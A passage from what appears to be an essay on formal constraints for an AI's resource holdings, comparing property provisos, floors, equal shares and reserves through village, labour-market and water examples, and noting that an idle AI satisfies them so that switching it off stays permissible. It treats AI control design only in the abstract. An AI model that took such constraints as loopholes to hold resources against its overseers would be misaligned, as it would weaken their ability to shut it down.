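Everyone can keep their hands off everyone else at the same time, but property rights can make it impossible for someone to avoid trespassing. If owners hold every square metre of the village and refuse to let the lodger in, she trespasses wherever she stands. Owners can comply with Nozick's proviso by letting others use what they took, unless they have already burned it. They can usually comply with Mack's proviso the same way, but if a thousand firms have each automated a few jobs, no single firm can restore the labour market.

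If ten people each need three litres of water a day and the valley supplies 24, nobody can provide a floor of three litres each. Equal shares are still possible, at 2.4 litres each. The takers can always respect a reserve by taking no more water, even when a drought has half emptied it.

An idle AI satisfies both boundary criteria and leaves a reserve untouched. This helps a designer who wants switching the AI off to be permissible at any time. Under either proviso, the AI may have to give others access to what it holds if they come to need it. A floor requires deliveries, which is why davidad lists constructive goals separately from prohibitions. Equal shares require a new division whenever a child is born.

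The bare criterion ignores the pattern of holdings. A criterion that includes property depends on who owns what, but not on how much anyone has. Once everyone has reached the threshold, a proviso or a floor lets the AI keep all the rest, while equal shares limit it to its own share. A reserve ignores both what people hold outside it and who uses what is inside. It keeps most of the properties in the table partly because it guarantees so little to any one person. If the AI leaves 300 cubic metres of groundwater a day for the town, the rule doesn't stop a few residents from using all of it.
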